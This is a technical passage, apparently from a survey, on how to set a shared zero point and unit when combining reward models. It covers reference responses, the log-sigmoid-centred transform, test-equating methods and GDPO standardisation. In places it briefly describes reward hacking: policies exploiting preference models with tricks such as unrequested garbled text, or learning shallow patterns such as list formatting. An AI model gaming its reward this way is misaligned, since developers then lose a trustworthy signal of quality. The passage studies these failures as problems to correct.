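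With an 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty changed which pairs the model got right more than how many. These are its accuracies, in per cent, on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs differ only subtly:

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

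Hong and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff, because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it. They trained a small policy against the λ = 0.001 reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges answers with a correction for length, it won 9.0% of comparisons, against 8.4% for a policy trained against a reward model without the penalty (λ = 0), and its answers were about 39% shorter. However, another team had trained and released the λ = 0 reward model, so some of the difference may come from other details of training.

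The training logs show the effect on the zero point most clearly. The released checkpoint's average rewards rose from about −11 to −5 as its policy improved, while the regularised model's stayed between about −1 and 1. Both are 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same preference dataset. A developer who took the minimum of their raw scores would in practice be using only the released checkpoint.

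Two of the alternatives in the same experiments also set the zero at a pair's midpoint, and both did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry loss with all four base models and on all four test sets. One adds separate terms that reward a positive score for the preferred response and a negative score for the other, which also drives the two scores further apart. The other divides the gap between the scores by √(r(x, y⁺)² + r(x, y⁻)²). Once the midpoint is at zero, this ratio equals √2 however large the gap is, so the model no longer learns from the loss how far apart the responses are. So the way a training method enforces its zero can affect the model's rankings more than the zero's location does.

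### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

A developer can also let the offset form and then remove it. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that reward models learn a bias tied to the prompt's template. Their method, Prompt Bias Calibration, estimates this bias during reward model training, then uses the estimate to correct the scores during reinforcement learning. They report that it works alongside existing corrections for length bias and further improves response quality.

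They describe a language model that, after training, prefers a particular format whatever format the prompt asks for. A pure offset cannot cause this harm, because it cancels in training. To favour one format, the bias has to raise the scores of some responses more than others, at least on what the paper calls marginal samples. The bias is then partly a ranking error, which no choice of zero would repair. An improvement from the method is therefore not evidence that the offset itself caused the harm.

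### The three models under an agreed zero

In the three-model example, the models score responses A and B as (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (1.5, 0). If we set zero by exactly the same rule for all three models on this prompt, any offsets they started with disappear. The rule could place zero at each model's score for A, its score for B, or the midpoint of the two.

| Agreed zero | Scores of A | Scores of B | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
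|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of A and B | 1, −1, 0.75 | −1, 1, −0.75 | A | A | Tie | A |
| Response A | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 2, −1.5 | A | A | A | A |
| Response B | 2, −2, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 | A | A | B | B |

Each row gives a definite answer, but the minimum's answer is different in every row, and the disagreement penalty's answer changes when the zero moves to B. All the models use the same zero within a row, so the results of these two rules depend on which zero is chosen, even when the models share it.

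The midpoint undermines the cautious rules, although it looks the most neutral of the three. It makes each model's score for B the negative of its score for A, so the two responses have the same standard deviation across models. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore ranks the pair exactly as the mean does. Taking the minimum selects the response that the model with the largest gap prefers, so the most extreme model determines the result, even though the rule is meant to protect the policy from one model's exaggerated score. The minimum gives a tie here because the first model prefers A by 2 points and the second prefers B by 2. If the first model's gap were 2.1, A would win.

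When one of the responses is the zero, every model gives it the same score, and rules that penalise low scores or disagreement tend to favour it. The votes don't justify giving either response this advantage, but the developer may have a reason to do so. If B is the current system's answer and the zero is set at B, a rule that uses the lowest score across models will replace B only when every model prefers the replacement.

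## Linking models through shared responses

Setting the zero at response B was one case of a more general method. If every model in an ensemble scores the same response to a prompt, the developer can subtract each model's score for that response from its other scores for the prompt. That response then scores zero on every model, whatever offsets the models had before. Exam boards similarly use shared questions to compare marks from different versions of a test. But an exam board needs only one or two constants to convert a whole test, while a reward model may need a new one for every prompt.

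### A reference response for each prompt

The shared response, y_ref, is the reference response. Subtracting its score from the score of y gives the centred score, r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the offset cancels and comparisons can identify the difference. Applying σ to the centred score gives the model's estimate of the probability that an annotator prefers y to the reference. The estimates may still differ between models, but a centred score of zero means an even chance in all of them.

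A reference response also helps where the penalty on the sum of each pair failed. In the earlier example, three answers had true qualities of 3, 1 and −1, and two models had learned from different pairs of them. One scored the answers 1, −1 and −3, and the other scored them 3, 1 and −1. If the developer takes the worst answer as the reference and subtracts its score from the others, both models score the answers 4, 2 and 0.

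The extra computation is small. Each model has to score one more response per prompt, so a group of eight candidates becomes nine.

The subtraction has two limits. First, the votes determine the difference between y and y_ref only if a chain of comparisons connects them. A stock reply that the developer writes after the annotators have finished appears in no comparison, so its score depends on how well the network generalises. Second, the subtraction does not change the unit of each model's scores, so a model trained on careful annotators' votes still gives larger score differences than one trained on careless annotators' votes for the same gap in quality.

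### From "better than the reference" to a reward

Wang and colleagues use the reference to decide what the policy should maximise. They begin with a yes-or-no variable G, which records whether a response is good, and they want the policy to write what the initial model π₀ would write if we kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response among the good ones is proportional to

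π₀(y|x) · P(G = 1 | x, y).

Raising the second factor to the power 1/λ lets the developer control how strongly the policy favours good responses. Training with a KL penalty on some reward u(x, y) leads to a policy proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(u(x, y)/λ), as the formula for the optimal policy showed. The two expressions match if

u(x, y) = log P(G = 1 | x, y).

The remaining problem is to get the probability of being good from a model that has only seen comparisons. Wang and colleagues solve it by definition, calling a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability, and the reward becomes

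u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

This is called the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transform. The definition needs a reference because comparisons contain no labels that mark single responses as good or bad.

The transform gives diminishing returns, so the policy gains most by improving its worst answers. The slope of u with respect to the raw score is 1 − p, where p is the chance of beating the reference. When a response is far below the reference, an extra raw point adds almost a full point to u. The slope falls to one half at the reference, and at 5 points above it an extra point adds less than 0.01.

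Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. The odds of winning are 99 to 1 for the first and 999 to 1 for the second. With λ = 1, training on raw scores therefore multiplies the likelihood of the better response relative to the other by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model is unlikely to measure it reliably. Training on raw scores still strongly favours whichever one the reward model happens to rate higher.

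### Why adding transformed rewards works like "and"

The same definition gives a rule for combining goals. Suppose that a response should be both helpful and harmless, and that the helpfulness and harmlessness models each have a reference. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the response beats the reference on each goal. The sum of the transformed rewards is

log p₁ + log p₂ = log (p₁p₂).

If the two judgements are independent, p₁p₂ is the probability that the response is good on both goals. Maximising the sum under a KL penalty then steers the policy towards responses that are good on both.

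Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses. The first has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each goal. The second has a 0.45 chance on one goal and a 0.99 chance on the other. Adding raw scores multiplies the odds, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 for the first response and (0.45/0.55) × 99 = 81 for the second, so training would favour neither. Adding transformed scores multiplies the probabilities instead, which gives 0.81 and about 0.45. With λ = 1, training then favours the first response by a factor of about 1.8.

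| | Balanced response | Lopsided response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference on each goal | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.99 |
| Centred raw scores | 2.20 and 2.20 | −0.20 and 4.60 |
| Sum of centred raw scores | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Sum of transformed rewards | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Chance of being good on both goals, if independent | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Far from the reference, log σ(t) is close to t when t is negative and close to 0 when t is positive. The sum is therefore roughly the total amount by which a response falls short of its references, so a large surplus on one goal cannot make up for a shortfall on another. Taking the minimum has a similar effect, but the result depends only on the worst goal.

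The independence assumption is that, for a given prompt and response, knowing whether the response is judged helpful does not change the chance that it is judged harmless. Helpful responses can still be more harmful on average. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because each reward model estimates only the chance of success on its own goal, and those chances do not determine how often a response succeeds on both.

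How much the independence assumption matters depends on the probabilities. If the chances of passing the two tests are 0.9 and 0.9, the probability of passing both is between 0.8 and 0.9, however the tests depend on each other. If they are 0.45 and 0.99, it is between 0.44 and 0.45. The balanced response in the example is therefore between 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to pass both. But if the chances are 0.5 and 0.5, the probability of passing both could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the product, 0.25, is little more than a guess.

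The assumption is clearly wrong for an ensemble whose members all estimate the same thing. If five identical models each give a response a 0.8 chance of beating the reference, the chance that it is better is still 0.8, but the product is 0.33. Adding the five transformed rewards multiplies one reward by five, which is equivalent to dividing the KL penalty coefficient by five. Because the "and" interpretation applies only to separate goals, the developer can average the transformed rewards of such an ensemble instead of adding them.

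### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

In a 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues tested the transform on models that are very small by current standards. They trained two reward models with 220 million parameters each, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, on preference data from Anthropic. The data contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, half of them held back for training the policy. They trained the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with PPO at a range of KL penalties.

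For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference, since a refusal is harmless enough. A refusal would be far too easy to beat on helpfulness, so for that goal they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the initial policy and used the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. To avoid sampling for every new prompt, they trained two more networks to predict the mean and standard deviation of the 64 scores, and calculated the percentile from these by assuming a normal distribution.

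Subtracting a percentile of a model's 64 scores removes the offset just as subtracting the score of a single response does, because adding a constant to every score raises the percentile by the same constant. But two models may reach their 85th percentiles at different responses, so what they share is the set of samples, not a single response. A score of zero then means that the response scores higher than about 85% of the initial policy's responses under that model.

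When policies were trained for one goal at a time, those trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw reward at every level of KL divergence. Wang and colleagues evaluated the answers with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a larger PaLM 2 model prompted to compare answers directly, in both orders. The transformed reward also led to fewer very low and very high scores. It weakened two patterns that policies had learned from the raw reward, which were formatting helpful answers as lists and telling people to consult a doctor, a lawyer or another professional.

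For the combined goal, Wang and colleagues compared the sum of transformed rewards with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. A response won if it beat the initial policy's median on both goals. Using the transformed sum produced more wins, both in training and in best-of-n selection with up to 191 samples. It led even in best-of-n selection and at low KL divergence, where there is little reward hacking, so they attribute that part of the gain to the "and" effect. At high KL divergence, results with the raw sum got worse and the gap became much larger.

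The evidence for the combined goal is weaker than for the single goals, because it relies on the judge that was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may share their mistakes. The criterion for winning also favors responses that are good enough on both goals, which the transform is designed to produce. A developer who wanted the best average of the two might prefer the raw sum.

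Two further runs on helpfulness tested the transform's components separately. Subtracting the reference without applying log σ left the results unchanged, as expected, because the offset cancels in training. Applying log σ without a reference gave worse results than the raw reward. This is direct evidence that a non-linear reward needs a suitable zero, but it doesn't show why the raw zero was unsuitable. The models' offsets may vary between prompts, or zero may be too high or too low for all prompts. A comparison with one well-chosen constant for all prompts would distinguish these explanations.

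Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSPF*, tested a version of the transform that uses one constant per model instead of reference responses for each prompt. They standardised the scores of three published reward models over a training set, subtracted each model's median score over that set, applied log σ, and added the results. On a test of human preferences, this combination picked the preferred response 59.5% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the plain average and 60.2% for the best single model. Subtracting one median per model leaves all the variation between prompts in place, so the small gain over the plain average is little evidence of how well reference responses would have done.

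### How testing organisations link scales

The College Board introduces a new form of the SAT, an American university admissions test, at every national test date. If one form is slightly harder than another, equal marks do not mean equal ability. In 1991 Cook and Eignor, in *An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods*, explained how testing organisations correct for this with item response theory, which models the chance that a person answers a question correctly. In a common version the chance is

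σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger candidates. If every question has a = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person competing against a question. As with reward models, adding a constant to all the abilities and difficulties changes nothing, so the zero is arbitrary. When a can vary, the unit is arbitrary too, because multiplying every θ and b by a number and dividing every a by it leaves the chances the same.

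Software for fitting these models has to choose a scale, and it usually sets the test takers' mean ability to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. If a second group is on average one standard deviation more able than the first, with the same spread, a question with a difficulty of 1 on the first group's scale will have a difficulty of 0 on the second's.

To link the scales, a testing organisation can put some of the same questions in both forms. These common questions, or anchors, should have the same difficulty in both, so any systematic difference shows how the scales differ. The simplest way of allowing for both zero and unit is mean-sigma linking, which finds the straight line that gives the anchors the same mean and standard deviation on both scales:

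slope = (standard deviation on scale 1) / (standard deviation on scale 2),
intercept = (mean on scale 1) − slope × (mean on scale 2).

In Cook and Eignor's example, 20 common questions have a mean difficulty of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in one analysis, and 0.43 and 0.97 in another. To convert difficulties from the second scale to the first, the slope is 1.06/0.97 ≈ 1.093 and the intercept is about 0.290, so a difficulty of 1 becomes about 1.38.

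Mean-sigma linking gives the same line in both directions, but ordinary regression does not. If two sets of anchor scores have a correlation of 0.7 and the correct slope is 2, regressing the first set on the second gives a slope of 1.4. Regressing the second on the first and inverting the equation gives a slope of 2.86. Cook and Eignor list this symmetry among the requirements for treating two forms as interchangeable.

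Mean-sigma linking uses only the questions' difficulties, although the chance of a correct answer also depends on their other parameters. Characteristic-curve methods compare the predicted chances of a correct answer across the whole range of ability, and choose the slope and intercept that bring the curves as close together as possible. The Haebara method compares the curves question by question, while the Stocking-Lord method compares their sums, which are the expected total marks. For reward models, the equivalent would be to match the predicted chances that one anchor response is preferred to another, so that even large errors in the gap between two very unequal responses would have little effect on the fit.

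An organisation can also avoid the conversion by analysing both forms together, which puts all the questions on one scale. This is called concurrent calibration. Hanson and Béguin (1999), in *Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters*, compared it with separate calibration followed by linking, using simulated results from 60-question mathematics tests. They varied the sample size (1,000 or 3,000 people per form), the number of common questions (10 or 20) and whether the two groups were equally able. Concurrent calibration had the smaller error more often than not, but Hanson and Béguin did not think this was enough to recommend giving up separate calibration. An earlier study they cite found separate calibration more accurate when there were few common questions.

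A developer who combines finished reward models usually has to calibrate them separately, because concurrent calibration would mean retraining them together. Separate calibration requires only their scores on the same texts.

Shared test-takers can serve as anchors in place of shared questions. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* describes a comparison in which the same candidates took both forms, and mean-sigma linking used their estimated abilities. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies the idea to language model benchmarks. It splits each benchmark into subsets of questions, estimates question difficulty separately in each subset, and links the subsets through the models, which all answer every question. It uses between 3,467 and 4,680 models per benchmark, far more anchors than most exams have.

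An essay test is even closer to reward modelling, with raters corresponding to reward models and essays to responses. In *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, different raters mark different groups of candidates, so each group's results have their own scale. Standard linear linking requires some candidates to belong to both groups.

### Why one conversion is too few

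Suppose that models A and B both score five anchor responses to one prompt, with these results:

| Anchor | Model A | Model B | 2B − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A's mean is 1, B's mean is 5, and A's standard deviation is twice B's. The slope is therefore 2 and the intercept is 1 − 2 × 5 = −9, so A = 2B − 9. If B scores a new response to this prompt at 5.2, that converts to 1.4 on A's scale.

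Suppose that on another prompt B's offset is 1 higher, while A's is unchanged. Every converted score is then too high by 2, because the conversion doubles the extra point. In general, if the offsets on the new prompt differ from those on the anchors' prompt by ΔC_A and ΔC_B, the error is 2ΔC_B − ΔC_A. This error is the same for all responses to the prompt, so it cannot change the order when the responses are ranked by weighted mean, but it can reverse the order when they are ranked by minimum.

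For example, suppose A scores two responses to the new prompt at 2 and 1. Without the extra offset, B's converted scores would be 0 and 1.5. The minimum of the two models' scores would be 0 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the developer would choose the second. With the offset, B's actual scores are 5.5 and 6.25, which convert to 2 and 3.5. The minimum is now 2 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the developer wrongly chooses the first.

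A reference response on the new prompt corrects the error. Suppose A scores it 0 and B scores it 5.5. Subtracting these reference scores leaves A's scores at 2 and 1 and changes B's to 0 and 0.75. Doubling B's scores to match A's unit then gives the correct values, 0 and 1.5. The slope from the original anchors is still useful, but the intercept has to come from the new prompt.

Linking exams takes only one or two constants per form because every candidate answers many questions. The answers connect the questions, as comparisons connect responses in the graph of the first section, so a shift in scale applies to the whole form. Preference data doesn't connect responses to different prompts. If the offsets vary freely, each conversion needs a separate intercept for every prompt, although one slope may work for all of them.

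Variation in the offsets can also distort the estimated slope. Suppose the anchors come from many prompts, and B's offset varies across prompts, independently of quality, with a variance of 0.5, the same as the variance of B's scores in the table. B's total variance is then 1, while A's is still 2, so mean-sigma linking gives a slope of √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of 2. A developer can avoid this by taking at least two anchors from each prompt and comparing only the score differences within prompts.

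### Calibration sets in recent systems

A calibration set is a fixed set of prompts and responses on which the developer fits the conversion. Several systems from 2026 use one, generally with a single conversion for each model. Zhang and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation of each model's scores on their training data and apply them unchanged to the test data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, do much the same, replacing model j's score s with (s − μⱼ)/τⱼ, where μⱼ is the model's zero point and τⱼ is its unit. They keep the calibration data separate from the data used for training, selection and final evaluation.

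Afrin and Shihab also note that this kind of conversion does not automatically remove offsets that vary by prompt. They write each converted score as the sum of the response's true quality, an offset for the model and prompt, and an error that depends on the response. They then show that the average disagreement between models is the sum of a term from the offsets and a term from the errors. If three models have remaining offsets of 1, 0 and −1 on a prompt, those offsets add 2/3 to the expected variance of the scores there, even if the models agree perfectly about which responses are better. A developer who treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty would wrongly mark that prompt as difficult.

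Some uses need a conversion but not a common scale. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models to predict how five researchers, two human and three language models, would rate research ideas. They fitted a conversion a·r + b, with a > 0, for each reward model, but left its scores in its own researcher's units. The human ratings ran from −2 to 2 and the language models' from 0 to 7. The units can differ because each policy trains against only one of the five reward models. The constant b cancels in GRPO, which they use for training, but the unit still matters because they subtract penalties for poor quality from the score. A penalty of 1 is a quarter of the range for a reward model of a human researcher and a seventh for the others.

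Storing references for each prompt is also practical. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a bank of reference responses that the developer samples once from a fixed model for every training prompt. The developer stores their rewards and, during training, counts how many references a new response beats. The method was designed for a single reward, but the same bank could link several models if each scored it. The count does not depend on a model's offset or unit, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the rewards leaves it unchanged. However, a bank of M responses distinguishes only M + 1 levels and cannot separate two responses that both beat the whole bank.

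### Choosing the reference

A shared reference makes the models' zeros comparable, but the result depends on which reference the developer chooses. If the reference is very poor, almost every response scores higher, log σ is nearly flat, and the policy has little left to gain. If the reference is far better than anything the policy can write, log σ is nearly a straight line and the transform has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest using a good response that the policy can produce.

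When there are several goals, the references act as weights. Lowering the helpfulness reference makes that goal easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues tuned their combined runs this way. In best-of-n selection, where equal weights had worked best for raw scores, they set both references at the initial policy's median. In reinforcement learning, where a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They thought further tuning might improve on these settings.

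In the exam literature, Cook and Eignor state that no procedure can equate tests of different abilities, or tests that differ greatly in difficulty or reliability. The same limit applies to reward models that measure different things. Mean-sigma linking gives a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model the same mean and spread on a calibration set, but it does not make a point of helpfulness worth a point of harmlessness.

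### Errors in the anchors' scores

Subtracting the reference's score also subtracts any error in it. If model k scores the reference too high by e, all its centred scores for that prompt are too low by e. Subtraction therefore replaces the model's original offset with −e, and it brings the models closer together only if these errors vary less across models than the offsets did. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, subtraction doubles the misalignment.

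Averaging several reference responses reduces the problem. If their errors are independent, the error of an average over m responses is 1/√m times that of a single response, so breaking even in this example takes four. But responses to the same prompt often resemble each other, and a model may misjudge them all in the same way, which makes averaging less effective.

Setting each model's zero at a high percentile of its scores can also introduce bias, because noisier models get higher zeros. Suppose that the sampled responses' true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that one model measures them perfectly while another adds independent errors with standard deviation 1. The second model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so their 85th percentile is 1.47 above the mean, compared with 1.04 for the first model. Using the 85th percentile therefore puts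 the noisier model's zero 0.43 higher. The median does not have this bias. Mean-sigma linking has a related one, because it includes a model's errors in its spread and so shrinks that model's scores too much.

Afrin and Shihab analyse a different case, in which a researcher subtracts one outside estimate of quality from every model's score in order to study the models' errors. Noise in that estimate enters all the apparent errors equally. If Σ is the true covariance matrix of the models' errors and the estimate's noise has variance τ², the apparent covariance is

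Σ + τ² · 11ᵀ,

where 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. The noise looks exactly like a mistake that all the models share, and it leaves their disagreement unchanged. Two estimates with independent noise solve the problem, because the covariance between the errors measured with one and the errors measured with the other is Σ. Afrin and Shihab recommend estimates of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, since two similar language models may well make the same mistakes.

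Testing organisations also often drop anchor questions whose difficulty has changed significantly between test dates, since these distort the slope and intercept, according to ACT's *Finding Stability Detecting Unstable Item Parameters in IRT Equating* (2022). *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes an automatic version, which fits a provisional mean-sigma line, removes the 10% of anchors farthest from it, and refits the line, repeating this up to five times. The method also gives more weight to questions with more answers, and repeats the linking across many plausible sets of difficulties so that uncertainty about the line carries over into later results. A developer could check a calibration set in the same way, but not a single reference response, because there would be no other responses to compare it with.

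### Anchors that differ from the responses

A straight line that fits the anchors may not fit other responses. Cook and Eignor advise that the questions two tests share should match the whole test in content and statistical properties and make up at least 20% of its length. A calibration set of short, factual answers could mislead a developer about long answers if one model rewards length and the other does not. Using a refusal as the reference could also mislead if the models treat refusals differently from ordinary text.

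Training makes the mismatch worse, because the policy moves away from the text on which the developer fitted the conversion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the distribution of rewards shifts as the policy improves, which invalidates conversions fitted on earlier versions. A fixed reward model still gives the old anchors the same scores, so rescoring them would not reveal a problem. The developer has to score some of the policy's recent responses with all the models and check whether the old line still fits.

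References have a similar problem under the log-sigmoid-centred transform. A policy that at first beats its references half the time may later beat them 99% of the time. At that point, one more point of raw reward adds only about 0.01 to the transformed reward. The developer can then sample new references from the improved policy, but all the models must score the same new references, and rewards from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

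## Standardising scores within each prompt

Within-prompt standardisation, which several training pipelines adopted in 2026, avoids outdated references by using the policy's current candidates as the yardstick. The developer rescales each model's scores over the candidates for a prompt,

zₖ(x, yᵢ) = (rₖ(x, yᵢ) − μₖ(x)) / σₖ(x),

and then adds the results. Here μₖ(x) and σₖ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of model k's scores for that prompt's candidates.

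Standardising removes both the offset and the unit. The offset cancels as it does in GRPO. The unit cancels because multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive number multiplies both the numerator and σₖ(x) by it. This holds even if the unit differs from prompt to prompt.

In the earlier example, three models scored responses A and B at (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (1.5, 0). With only two candidates, standardisation turns every pair of scores into +1 and −1, however large the gap. Combining the scores then amounts to a majority vote, which A wins two to one whatever the models' offsets. With more candidates, standardisation preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between a model's scores within a prompt, but not their absolute sizes.

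### The order of operations

GRPO already standardises rewards within a group, but developers with several rewards have usually added them first and standardised the sum. The offsets cancel in either order. The units do not, because rₖ − μₖ = σₖzₖ, so the advantage becomes

(σ₁z₁ + … + σ_K z_K) / (standard deviation of the sum).

Adding the rewards before standardising is therefore equivalent to standardising each reward first and then weighting it by its spread on that prompt. A reward with ten times the spread of another gets ten times the weight, although nobody chose that weighting.

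Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reverse the order in *GDPO* (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), which standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results. They argue for this mainly because adding the rewards first can hide differences between outcomes, rather than because the rewards differ in spread. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and the first response fails both. If the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, while GDPO gives the same advantages in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

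GDPO then standardises the sums over the whole batch, so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Because the sums already average zero on every prompt, this step only divides them all by the same number and does not bring back any offsets. Some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge without it.

### Tests of the two orders

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format and a reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls. They then trained models to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens, with a reward of 0 or 1 for a correct answer and another for keeping to the limit. These are some of the results, in per cent, with AIME standing for a difficult American mathematics competition:

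| Task and model size | Measure | Adding first (GRPO) | Standardising first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool use, 3 billion | Accuracy | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | Correct format | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, 7 billion | Accuracy | 50.2 | 53.1 |
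| | Over the limit | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The tool-use figures are averages over five runs. Across three models and five maths benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so Liu and colleagues' description of GDPO as consistently better is true of length but not quite of accuracy. In a coding test with three rewards, GDPO reduced bugs and overlong answers on all four benchmarks, while the share of tests passed stayed within a percentage point of GRPO's.

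Length may have improved most because standardising pass-or-fail rewards magnifies rare failures. Suppose that 8 of 16 responses are correct, and that only one response, a correct one, is too long. If the developer adds the two rewards before standardising, the overlong correct response and a short wrong one both total 1, so they get the same advantage. If the developer standardises each reward first, correctness contributes +1 or −1, but the overlong response gets −3.87 for length because it is the only one to fail that test. Its total is then −2.87, compared with −0.74 for a short wrong answer. Equal weights after standardisation therefore penalise a failure most on the test that almost every response passes.

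All of these rewards come from fixed rules or known answers, so they have no arbitrary offset, and the results bear only on the choice of unit. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) report an ablation that also bears only on the unit and isolates the effect of the order of operations. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths without an answer key, using two rewards computed from the model's own output. One is the share of sampled answers that agree with a response's answer. The other is the model's confidence in its own words, and it varies much more.

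With seven responses per prompt and the same random seeds, standardising the rewards before adding them reached a peak accuracy of 73.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 69.4% for adding them first. By step 280, the accuracies were 67.2% and 46.5%, respectively. Joarder and colleagues also measured how strongly each reward affected the policy. The confidence reward's gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's when they added first, but the two were similar in size when they standardised first.

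The ablation has only one run for each order, and it tests a case where letting one reward dominate is unusually harmful. In other runs, training on confidence alone eventually drove GSM8K accuracy to zero. Adding the rewards before standardising them might do less harm if the reward with the larger spread were also the more reliable one.

The gain was much smaller in a test that included a Bradley-Terry reward model. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on two rewards. One was PickScore, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to about 500,000 human comparisons, and the other was a checklist of whether the image matches the prompt. They standardised each reward over 24 images per prompt. For the generator FLUX.1-dev, training on both rewards raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, whereas training on either one alone lowered the other.

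However, the standardised version won only 51.3% of comparisons against a generator trained on a plain weighted sum. The test set had 1,000 prompts, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the result is compatible with no difference. A weighted sum may already balance two rewards well enough that standardising them helps little.

Other papers have still adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) has since added it to its discussion of training with several rewards.

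### Statistics per prompt and per batch

A developer can also compute each reward's mean and standard deviation over a whole batch of prompts. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this and describes its scheme as GDPO-style. But subtracting a batch mean, like the global shifts described earlier, doesn't remove the variation in C(x), which inflates the batch standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and the offsets between prompts have a standard deviation of 2, the batch standard deviation is about 2.24, and dividing by it shrinks a one-point gap within a prompt to about 0.45.

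The leftover offset cancels if the next step only compares candidates for the same prompt. But in this system, a separate judge first checks each image for known tricks that exploit the preference model, such as unrequested garbled text. If it finds one, the system changes a positive preference score to zero and leaves a zero or negative score unchanged. Whether this veto works therefore depends on the prompt's offset.

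Suppose two images without tricks each have a standardised preference score of 2, and a third image, which uses a trick, scores 3. The veto cuts the 3 to 0, so the third image ranks last. If the prompt's offset were 5 lower, the scores would be −3, −3 and −2. The veto would leave them unchanged, and the image with the trick would still rank first. With per-prompt statistics, zero would be the average of the candidates' scores, so a flagged image could never score above average after the veto.

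The full recipe raised the generator FLUX.2-dev by 69 points on a public leaderboard. The recipe also includes a new preference model trained on about 5 million votes, so the gain is weak evidence about the choice of statistics.

The zero and the unit need not come from the same set of responses. A developer can subtract each prompt's own mean but divide by one standard deviation per model, calculated from the deviations within many prompts:

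| Zero | Unit | Removes each prompt's offset | Keeps small gaps small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mean | Prompt standard deviation | Yes | No |
| Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | No | Yes |
| Prompt mean | One within-prompt standard deviation per model | Yes | Yes |

The last option assumes that a model's unit is roughly the same on every prompt, which full within-prompt standardisation does not.

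### Ranks and percentiles

Replacing scores with ranks goes further than standardising them, because any transformation that preserves order leaves ranks unchanged. If a model scores four responses at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10, standardisation gives −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73, while the ranks are evenly spaced. Using ranks limits how much one model's exaggerated score can affect an ensemble, but it discards the information that the first three responses are nearly equal.

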